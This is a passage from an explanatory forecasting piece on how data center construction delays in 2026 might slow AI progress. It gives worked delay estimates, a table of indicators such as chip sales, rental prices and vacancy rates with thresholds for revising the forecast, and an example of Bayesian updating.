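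The most common mistake was to treat late projects as a fall in construction. Axios reported that nearly 6 gigawatts opened in 2025, a record. If half of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 were late, the other half would still exceed that record by about a third.

The forecast also implies a much shorter delay to AI than it first suggests. If 40 percent of projects open six months late, the time-lost formula gives a delay of about two months. Only about three weeks of that is a new slowdown, from the additional 14 percentage points, because the recent growth trend already includes the 26 percent of projects that were late in 2025.

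### What to watch

A forecaster can avoid arguing about each headline by choosing in advance which numbers would change the estimate. The levels in this table are judgments, set far enough from recent values that ordinary variation should seldom reach them:

| Indicator | Recent level | Level that matters | How to change the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power of AI chips sold | Growing 2.5-fold a year | Below 1.8-fold for a full year | Add about 4 months of delay per year it lasts |
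| Chip rental prices | Up about 30% by May 2026, mixed in late November | Falling for two or three quarters | Stop treating chips as the scarcest input |
| Empty space in the main US data center markets | 1.4% | Above 5% | Look for weak demand instead of missing permits or power |
| States with pauses of a year or more | New York | States with a quarter of planned US capacity | Raise the delay from opposition to as much as 4 months, less leakage |
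| Blocked projects that reappear | Perhaps half | Less than a third | Increase estimates of net loss by at least a third |
| Federal power to stop a model's release | None | Congress passes a law | Add the approval time to each release, but not to capacity |

The first indicator needs a full year of data because chip sales can dip between generations of Nvidia chips. The vacancy rate, from Vincent, helps distinguish a shortage of customers, which would raise it, from a shortage of sites, which keeps it low.

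The more often an indicator gives false alarms, the less it should change a forecast. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of a lasting slowdown at 20 percent, and an indicator reaches its threshold 60 percent of the time when a slowdown is coming and 15 percent of the time when it isn't. Once it does, the chance of a slowdown rises to 50 percent (0.12 out of 0.24). A second indicator should raise that estimate much less if both have the same cause, as when a canceled order reduces both chip sales and rental prices.

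The indicators also change at different times, starting with permits and loans. Goldman Sachs estimates that construction typically takes 18 to 24 months once a developer has its permits, so refusals at the end of 2026 will mainly affect how much capacity opens in the second half of 2028. Until then, installed capacity could keep growing quickly.
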